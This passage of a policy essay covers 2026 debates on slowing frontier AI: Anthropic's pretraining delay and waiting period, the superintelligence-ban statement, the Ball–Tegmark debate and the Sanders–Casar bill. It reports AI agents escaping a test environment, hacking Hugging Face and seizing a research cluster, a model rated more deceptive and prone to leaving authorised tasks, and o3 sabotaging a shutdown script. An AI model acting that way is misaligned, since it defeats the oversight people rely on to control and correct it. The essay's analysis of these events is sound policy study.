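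Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and suggest a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust*.

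Guidance might be enough to protect companies that share test methods or warn each other about incidents. It would give much weaker protection to agreements on release dates or on how fast models may improve, which are the ones that would slow development. A law that sets the same limit for everyone avoids this problem, because companies can obey it without agreeing on anything with each other.

### What the companies did next

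OpenAI has given up the most so far. In August, before Amodei's essay, it said it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity risks, but it released the model on 3 September. Later that month it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

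OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. *The Wall Street Journal* had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Shelving a nearly finished product goes further than signing a statement, but the commercial cost was limited because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

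Other releases showed little sign of restraint. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and reported that it scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

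Release dates are an imperfect measure of pace, because a model released in November may have been mostly trained before September, and a company can release several versions of one model. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace on well-defined tasks is better evidence, because it covers October, the month after Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

Anthropic has a better record on evaluators. It agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and by the end of November Amodei had written that embedded evaluators had begun work. Outsiders could not have produced METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace from public benchmarks alone, which shows why inside access is valuable. However, Anthropic's redactions limit how much the public can learn from that access.

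### A speed limit measured in days

In his sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, but this decision came too late to affect Fable 5.2.

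The delay let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems, many with the help of the company's own models. Dozens of technical staff have moved from building models to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. These moves may slow development more than a late start does, because they take researchers away from making models more capable.

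Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is a short time for society. The length of task that models can finish has been doubling about every four months, so six weeks is roughly a third of a doubling period. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 7% or 8% that morning, though a single day's trading is little evidence of how investors would react to a delay of a year.

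The most novel measure is a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

A 14-day wait costs much less than 14 days of progress, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic, and the new one makes it twice as fast. During the wait the company does

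14 × 1.7 = 23.8

days' worth of unaided research, when the new model would have allowed 28. It can make up the missing 4.2 in about two days once the wait is over. On the same assumptions a 90-day wait would set the company back by about two weeks.

The wait matters more if AI research speeds up suddenly. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the company would lose nearly 12 days of progress during a 14-day wait and about 75 during a 90-day wait. The wait also limits how often a new model can help build a better one, to at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait and between four and six with Amodei's longer one. The rule is therefore a sensible precaution against runaway recursive self-improvement, if the wait is long enough, but it would do little to slow development at its present rate.

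Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost worthless. He calculates that humanity gains 6 × 14 = 84 days, assuming that the point of no return is six model generations away and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. In his analogy of a car driving in fog, he now thinks the car is slowing only to 85 kilometres an hour. Because work with the older model continues during each wait, the real gain is less than 84 days unless each new model speeds up research enormously.

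Häggström also asks why Anthropic will not adopt the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends. Competition is the obvious reason, but Häggström argues that someone who might be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever rivals do. This view is called Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness, and researchers and bloggers debated it in late November. Amodei rejects it and considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

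More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with much of what Amodei asks of Congress but calls even the best safety practice Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". He doubts that a company can set a good example for its rivals without also pushing them to race faster.

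### From a promise to a law

The sequel proposes that Congress require much more than Anthropic has promised to do alone. Besides the evaluators and the waiting period, it would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. These rules would cover unreleased models like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, and would address part of Karpf's complaint about voluntary evaluators.

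Amodei also proposes capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model above a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match. A company that failed to meet the standard would have to pause until it did, even though Amodei says he opposes pauses. How much the law slowed development would depend on where officials set the thresholds and how they judged safety.

He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. An incumbent seeking rules to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite on both points, so these requests are some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture.

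Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time. Unlike a targeted prohibition, these limits would allow some superintelligence.

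## Prohibiting only superintelligence

Altman and Brockman would let companies build some superintelligence, within limits. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by more than 70,000 people, instead asks governments to prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Developers could keep building other AI in the meantime.

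### The 2025 statement and its signatories

The institute released the statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names two of the signatories in its title. Others included Steve Bannon; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; five Nobel laureates; and a priest who advises the pope on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

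Mowshowitz, who signed the statement himself, counted 32,214 signatures in its first days (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). By 26 July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had collected for the same petition. That is more than twice as many as the 2023 pause letter has. The demand has also gained new advocates since the Hugging Face break-in. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

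The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release used "most" instead of "essentially all", which would cover many more systems. The preamble is the better guide to what signatories meant because they saw it when they signed.

The heads of the leading AI companies were missing from the institute's announcement. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not call for a halt to any activity. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the most thorough criticism of the institute's statement. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

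The case for prohibiting superintelligence and nothing else rests on four premises:

1. Nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.
2. People can have most of AI's benefits without one.
3. Lawmakers can draw a usable line between superintelligence and other AI.
4. Governments can enforce that line.

Someone who accepts all four claims has a strong reason to want the prohibition and little reason to want a broader one. But rejecting one of the claims does not have to mean letting companies continue. For example, a person who thinks nobody can draw the line between superintelligence and other AI may conclude that governments should prohibit more.

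### Could anyone control it?

Someone can support the prohibition because they think the chance of losing control is too high to accept, without being as certain of disaster as Yudkowsky and Soares are.

Max Tegmark and three graduate students at MIT tried to calculate that chance. They studied what he calls the most popular plan, in which people supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, that AI supervises a smarter one, and so on. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92% of the time, Tegmark said in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that the podcast Doom Debates released on 21 November 2025. The result depends heavily on the model of supervision used, and nobody can check it against a real superintelligence.

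Altman and Brockman accept part of the premise. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An AI whose goals exactly matched people's might still make decisions that nobody could check or overrule.

Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies remain free to launch a superintelligence without meeting any safety standard. The estimates cover slightly different events, but that explains little of the gap. Ball doubts that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. He also points out that people have always used technology to improve technology, making better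 iron with iron tools and better computers with computers, and no such feedback loop has ever run out of control. Tegmark replies that people took part in all those loops and controlled how fast they ran.

Tegmark cites thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, to show that a company can release something terrible without knowing it. He wrongly says it harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug, and the roughly ten thousand victims were mostly in other countries. The true history supports his argument better, because the FDA spared the United States the worst of the harm by demanding evidence before the drug could be sold.

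The Hugging Face break-in has since weakened Ball's argument about release, because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. A company can lose control of a model during testing, even if it is careful about which models it sells.

### What people would give up

Supporters of the prohibition think people would lose little by it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a signatory whom Hardin quotes, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Tegmark says people could still have AlphaFold and self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save over a million lives a year. He would rather have a safe superintelligence in twenty years than rush to build one in three.

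Those are easy examples, since neither system can do much else. Ball describes a harder one, a hypothetical system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, made a century of scientific progress in five or ten years, and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. It also speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous.

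If models well short of superintelligence can do that, people lose less by stopping there. But a prohibition that also covered Ball's system would cause large losses for patients as well as AI companies. The second premise therefore depends on how well the third draws the line between prohibited and permitted systems.

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues for building superintelligence and rejects the whole comparison. Its writer belongs to a group who regard giving birth to "our superintelligent mind children" as a cosmic duty. They don't accept better medicine from lesser AI as a substitute, because they value the existence of the superintelligence itself. The four premises don't answer this objection, which is about whether people ought to stay in charge. Most people, including nearly everyone else in this debate, think they should.

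The same writer also argues that a petition won't stop superintelligence, because companies ignored the 2023 letter and investors and armed forces want the technology too much. If Western countries did forbid it, the writer adds, China, rogue states or criminals would build it instead, and only a good superintelligence could then protect people from a bad one. China is a serious rival, but criminals seem unlikely to train a frontier model while doing so takes tens of thousands of chips. The argument about a good superintelligence also assumes that somebody knows how to build one on purpose. Anyone who could demonstrate that knowledge would have made much progress towards meeting the statement's first condition.

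### Where the line would go

Ball's main objection is that a law needs a definition and superintelligence is a nebulous idea. He predicts that legislators would ban whichever model came two generations after the current one. If GPT-5 were the current model, for example, they would allow GPT-6 but ban GPT-7 as too frightening, regardless of what it could do.

Some signatories also doubt the line, but for the opposite reason. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, one signatory argues that the prohibition should also cover AGI. The owner of an AI that can do everything a person can do and never sleeps could turn it into a superintelligence by adding hardware to make it think faster, or by running many copies. Progress in the board game Go gives this some support. Bensinger and colleagues note that within a year AI went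 from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. If general ability rises as steeply, a law that allows AGI but forbids superintelligence might leave very little time between the two.

Tegmark, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and others developed a scale to measure progress towards AGI, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A regulator could use such a scale to judge when AGI is near. But a score of 100% would mean that AGI had arrived, and the prohibition proposed in the statement covers superintelligence, which is more advanced.

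Defenders of the statement say nobody should read it as a draft law. Mowshowitz thinks it is meant to make widely known that many people oppose building superintelligence under present conditions. Tegmark calls the vagueness deliberate, "not a bug, but a feature". He argues that people agreed child labour was wrong before anyone had settled the age at which childhood ends, and that their agreement gave experts a reason to work out the details. Ball answers that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Both are right. Tegmark's point is a good defence of signing the statement, but it doesn't show that the details can be worked out, as the third premise requires. Sanders and Casar found in 2026 how hard it is to work them out.

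Mowshowitz offers a reading that needs no exact definition, in which nobody may take an action that has a substantial chance of directly bringing about a superintelligence. He adds that the loudest critics do not expect superintelligence for years, so by their own forecasts the rule would hardly affect anyone until then. This fairly answers Krishnan, who called the statement an attempt to stop AI while saying that AGI was not coming soon. The argument is less reassuring to companies now that some forecasters expect AI to outdo top experts at nearly everything by 2028.

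### Ball's case against enforcement

Ball thinks people signed a pleasant sentence without considering the policy it would require. He wrote that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign".

A prohibition in one country leaves every other country free to go ahead, so Ball argues that without worldwide coordination, somebody will build a superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. Coordination would require a body able to stop anyone on earth from building one, and he expects that body to have essentially unchecked power.

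He then asks how anyone would learn enough to lift the prohibition. He says researchers can't settle whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, so they would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligent system and study it in confinement. Since the law would forbid this, governments would have to authorise a special group to do it. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, possibly as part of a global cartel of governments.

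Ball fears tyranny more than anything else, including losing a race to China. He imagines a state in which a few people control a decisive tool of violence, a middle class lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass has little say over anything. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, make this considerably more likely.

Ball holds these views even though he thinks superintelligence is likely. In an interview with Robert Wiblin a month before the statement appeared, he put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 80–90%. He opposed one Californian AI safety bill in 2024 but supported a milder successor in 2025. He worries that early rules are hard to undo. In the debate, he says the FDA tests drugs on large groups of patients because its founders thought a disease was the same in everyone. Many cancers turn out to need treatment tailored to one patient, but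 a whole industry now depends on the old way of testing.

Ball's critics accept that a world authority would be dangerous but deny that it is the only option. The blogger Scott Alexander questioned Ball's assumptions about how governments would enforce the prohibition and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Others pointed out that countries already forbid technologies they consider unsafe without giving anyone unchecked power.

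The present course also concentrates power. Ball told Wiblin that it would be "a really big problem for us" if OpenAI were ever worth $50 trillion, and he hopes that freely available models will act as a counterweight. Only a handful of companies can afford frontier training, so a public monopoly on superintelligence would probably replace control by those few companies. One can reasonably prefer the companies, which at least compete and have to obey the law. But it is hard to see how freely available models would keep them in check if only they had superintelligence.

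Much of Ball's fear comes from the conditions for lifting the prohibition. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and that the idea of waiting "until proven safe" concerned him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had taken those words for a concession to people like Ball. But Ball's reaction makes sense, because governments need only inspectors to enforce a permanent prohibition, whereas one that ends when superintelligence is proven safe also requires people to work on the proof. Those people may be the only ones allowed to work with superintelligence at all.

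### Tegmark's reply

Tegmark opened the debate by defending the statement, but when the host asked how a law would define superintelligence, he said the law wouldn't need to define it. He said legislators could require safety standards, as they do for medicines and aircraft. If credible experts thought a system could cause serious harm, its maker would have to convince independent specialists that the harm was unlikely enough to accept. The maker of a very powerful system would have to show that it could keep the system under control. A company that failed could try again when it had better evidence.

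This would have much the same effect as a prohibition as long as nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. It would also reward whoever learned how first. Tegmark notes that drug companies compete to finish clinical trials because approval is worth a fortune, and he would like AI companies to compete over safety in the same way.

Ball replied, correctly, that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban. He also thought it required the wrong kind of proof. Aviation regulators check positive claims about an aircraft's parts, such as the composition of the metal in a turbine blade, and do not ask the manufacturer to prove that the aircraft will never crash. Tegmark countered with nuclear power, where he says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building.

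Engineers can make that calculation because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model, which has no separate parts to test. The standard would also have to be far stricter than the one for reactors. If a superintelligence carried a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be

8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 800,000

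deaths a year. Tegmark has avoided the problem of defining superintelligence by accepting a harder problem of measurement. That may be a good exchange for someone who wants caution, because the developer has to solve the measurement problem before it can proceed.

Ball also had a political objection. He would not worry much about a panel, even the Supreme Court, that voted on each new model and considered only whether it was likely to take over the world. He expected the panel to approve every model for the foreseeable future. But he thought unions and threatened industries would soon get other criteria added, starting with job losses, and use them to block models that are good for nearly everyone. Sanders's data centre bill, introduced four months later, partly supports his prediction, since its conditions for resuming construction include preventing AI from displacing workers.

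Tegmark said he would be happy to begin with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a model will not overthrow the US government. Ball said he was open to asking companies for guarantees based on tests of their models, depending on the details. By then they disagreed less about the first step than about whether politicians would stop at it. In closing, Ball said that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

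### Could the two conditions ever be met?

The signatories' scientific condition is a consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is stricter than a consensus that it *can* be. Besides having a reliable method, scientists would have to predict that developers will use it properly every time, under commercial pressure.

The signatories named nobody to certify this. One candidate is the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the panel warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". Any certifying body will have trouble finding judges. Tegmark wants independent scientists with no money at stake, but many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them. Excluding these employees would prevent the companies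 from voting on their own permits, but the body would lose a great deal of knowledge.

Public buy-in raises different difficulties. The signatories did not say which public they meant, and a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya just as much. They also did not say whether a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote would count. Poll results can be interpreted in very different ways. In the institute's own survey, 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", but many of the others may simply have wanted some regulation. A vote to repeal the prohibition would be a clearer test, at least within one country.

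Sceptics suspect that neither condition could ever hold. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, would have met them. The signatories' varied motives add to this suspicion. Tegmark, who spoke to many of them, says Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, while Bannon feared that workers would come to depend on handouts and religious leaders worried about human dignity. A proof of safety might satisfy Mullen, but not someone who objects to a world in which machines do all the work, and such a person could withhold buy-in forever. That is a legitimate use of the condition, but it makes the prohibition less temporary than the wording suggests.

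Ball argues that researchers must build a superintelligence to test it. One of his critics thinks developers can prove safety in advance. Mowshowitz disagrees with both and says that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and that developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Researchers could gather some of the evidence from weaker systems, though Yudkowsky and Soares would say that good behaviour in an AI too weak to kill anyone reveals little about how a more capable one would behave.

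Tegmark compares AI research with experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which scientists may do only in special laboratories and with prior approval. A partial answer would be for governments to likewise permit work on the most advanced systems only at a few secure sites. This would recreate Ball's authorised group, though several competing groups under public supervision would be less alarming than one. It would also require reliable confinement, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment meant to hold them.

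### Who has to prove what

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, previously argued for prohibiting AGI as well as superintelligence, in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). By September 2026, he would allow a company to proceed if it first demonstrated control to an independent authority with high assurance. Marcus prefers this condition to a permanent ban. In his response to the UN meetings that month, Aguirre asked every country to license AI companies and require them to "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe" before development and before release.

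This changes who carries the burden of proof. Ball would let companies develop and release new technology unless they act recklessly or with gross negligence, and would leave courts to deal with most harm afterwards. He concedes that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic and nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction.

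| Rule | Who has to prove what | What happens if nobody can prove anything |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | The injured person, that the developer was at fault | Development continues |
| The 2025 statement | Scientists in general, that superintelligence will be safe; the public must also want it | Superintelligence stays forbidden to everyone |
| Aguirre's licence | Each developer, that it can control its own system | That developer may not build that system |

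The last column matters most at present because nobody can prove much about the danger. When one well-informed person puts it at 0.01% and another at over 90%, whoever has to produce the proof will usually lose. A licence and a prohibition would therefore both stop superintelligence today. They would differ later if one company learned to control its systems before the rest of the field agreed that anyone could. Under the statement, that company would still have to wait for consensus and public support.

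Aguirre's rule would also require a company to get permission for a general and autonomous system that was nowhere near superintelligent. More developers would therefore have to apply, and Ball's fears about licensing would extend to them. The rule's effect depends heavily on how strictly the authority reads the requirement. Engineers in other fields sometimes achieve "high assurance", but nobody can honestly give a guarantee before development, when there is no finished model to test.

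OpenAI has accepted a version of the same burden. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Their limits on superintelligence could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be right if OpenAI itself decided when confidence was high enough, but much weaker if Aguirre's independent authority decided.

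Aguirre wants governments to halt, not license, the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), called on companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement. A rule against this activity is easier to apply than one against superintelligence, because a company knows whether it is using a model to design the next one. But Claude already does much of this work at Anthropic under human supervision, so the rule would have to specify how much help from a model is allowed.

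## Writing a prohibition into law: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. Walker calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. A criminal law, unlike a public statement, must define what it prohibits precisely enough for a prosecutor to use, so the bill contains two definitions of superintelligence, a list of six forbidden traits and a compute threshold.

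Part of the bill is permanent and part is temporary:

| Provision | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Any system that meets either definition | Permanently |
| Ban on precursor characteristics | Any system with at least one of six traits | Permanently |
| Pause | Systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Until a new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
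| Charters and approval | Companies that build or sell advanced AI | From the end of the pause onwards |

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The sponsors narrowed their main definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. In their summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Stan describes the introduced version as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press story that ran in Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) uses the word "exceeds". Matching human performance is therefore no longer enough, and "most" is a stricter test than "a broad range".

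OpenAI's release of Astra on the day of the announcement shows why the change matters. The company's president thought the model might qualify as AGI. If it did, it would have met the "match or exceed" definition almost automatically, and the sponsors would have proposed to ban a product that had just gone on sale.

The introduced wording still doesn't specify which people a system has to outperform. Suppose a model is tested on 100 kinds of cognitive task and does better than the average adult on 80 of them. It beats trained specialists on 45 and ties with them on 10, and it beats every living person on 5. The model is a superintelligence under either wording if the comparison is with the average adult. If the comparison is with specialists, it probably counts under the 3 September summary, with 55 wins and ties, but not under the introduced bill, with 45 wins. It is far from superintelligence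 in the usual sense, because it beats everyone on only 5 tasks. The result also depends on how testers divide cognitive work into tasks, since splitting mathematics into thirty tasks and counting cooking as one will favour the machine.

The other definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Performance at ordinary work doesn't count, so a model that excelled at biology and hacking but was poor at law could qualify. Evaluators can't safely test this ability directly, so they would have to infer it from smaller exercises, such as whether the model can spread through a simulated network. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that such exercises reveal little. The 3 September summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, so a model able to run an effective propaganda campaign might also qualify.

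The bill needs its own definition of superintelligence partly because people in Washington are using the word more loosely. The week the bill appeared, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported. A week later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology revised its web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which now uses the phrase for the agency's general work on AI testing and standards. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, renamed its AI policy programme in November. Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* applies the term to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions", as some current models arguably do.

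Supporters of the bill answer complaints about vagueness by pointing out that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. Resistbot's petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, attributes this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such laws work well when an agency publishes its interpretation before anyone has to obey it, but less well when they define crimes. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids, so the new department would have to turn the bill's definitions into published tests before prosecutors could rely on them with much confidence.

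### Do present models have the forbidden traits?

The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It covers these traits because a company might not discover that it had built a superintelligence until it was too late. Deployment includes internal use, according to Reason. The ban would also apply to anyone who had downloaded the weights of such a model or invested in it.

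Together, Reason and Roll Call describe five of the six traits: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sixth is probably resisting shutdown, because Sen. Bernie Sanders's office named "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities the bill would forbid.

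Hacking is the clearest case. OpenAI's agents got out of a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems, according to Sanders's office. Safeguards make such attacks by public products much less likely, but they don't remove the underlying ability. Defenders want that ability too, since a model that can find a security flaw can usually help someone exploit it. Anthropic, for example, used its own models to find flaws in its systems.

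The evidence on AI research is nearly as strong. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August, and METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Reason concedes that whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but argues that "automate" carries no such qualifier. A defence lawyer would reply that a model which leads a quarter of the work, under supervision, has not automated the process. That defence may not last, since Claude's share was under 1% in February.

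The risk with weapons depends on how much better a person does with the model's help than with a library and a search engine, a difference researchers call uplift. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make such a weapon. That is well short of proof that it would, although models have improved a great deal since.

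Smaller specialised systems raise the same worry. Sanders's office points out that people have recently used AI to create new viruses. In 2025, for example, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used genome models called Evo to design viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Training the largest Evo model took about a fifth of the operations that would trigger the pause, but the ban on precursors applies to any system with a listed trait. Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", but in virus design, the ability to make them may be hard to separate from the ability to make weapons.

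Almost every chatbot can deceive people, in the sense that it can write a convincing lie on request. Even Meta's much weaker Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy in 2022, misled human opponents about its plans. If the clause instead means that a model deceives people for its own purposes, it describes something rarer and more worrying. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved but still possesses.

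It is harder to say whether models can modify their own functions. A trained model does not normally change its own weights while it runs. An agent can save notes for itself, rewrite the software around it and, given enough chips, train an altered copy. Some of OpenAI's agents gained full control of a research cluster in July, which might have given them enough chips. Whether any of this counts as self-modification depends on whether the "system" is the weights alone or also includes everything around them. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, as Stan describes it, lists this ability as a warning sign, which sounds milder than a ban.

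The evidence that models resist being switched off is weaker. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The Hugging Face agents replaced their message board after staff wiped it, but the staff had not known what the board was for, so the agents were not really defying an order.

Under the bill, a single trait is enough to make a system illegal. Frontier models can clearly hack and, on a literal reading, deceive, so Reason is right that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have.

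When the pause ends, a developer could resume large training runs, but only for models with none of the six traits. Nobody knows how to build a capable language model that is unable to deceive, so the permanent ban, read literally, would still forbid most of what the end of the pause was supposed to allow.

### Would the sponsors mind?

Sanders and Casar may not regard this as a mistake. When they announced the bill, Casar said Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control". The sponsors also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development" if its technology outgrew the company's ability to operate it safely. OpenAI made a similar promise that year, as Anthropic had in 2023. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honor its promise. OpenAI's decision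 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which became public five days after the bill was introduced, is some evidence against that claim.

Those promises covered safeguards as well as abilities. Under them, a company could keep a dangerous model if it protected the model well enough. The ban on precursors, as Reason describes it, applies to any model with the prohibited trait, whatever its safeguards. A company whose model could hack but had excellent safeguards would be in the same legal position as one that published the model's weights for anyone to use.

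The department's duties might soften the rule. According to the summary of 3 September, it would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might get time to train a trait out of its model before being prosecuted. That could work for a tendency to resist shutdown. It is much less likely to work for the ability to do AI research, which consists largely of writing code, reading papers and designing experiments, because customers pay for those skills too. A better draft would set a test and a maximum score for each trait and take safeguards into account, but it would be longer, and companies would train their models to score just below the limit.

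### What the pause would stop

The pause depends on a number, so it is much easier to apply. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model to exceed 10^25 operations, since outside estimates put its training run at about twice that. OpenAI has never confirmed a figure. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model from July 2024 that anyone can download, for outsiders to work it out. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each of the model's weights and each fragment of training text:

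6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as many operations as the threshold allows, and outsiders guess that Mythos Preview took about 100 times as many.

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to hold the field roughly where it was, but Sanders and Casar would cut new training runs to about half the size of GPT-4's. The resulting models would still be better than those of 2023, because training methods have improved. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the lower of the two rates used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations in September 2026 would achieve as much as a run 3^3.5 ≈ 47 times as large would have when GPT-4 appeared, 3.5 years earlier. That larger run would be about 23 times the size of GPT-4's.

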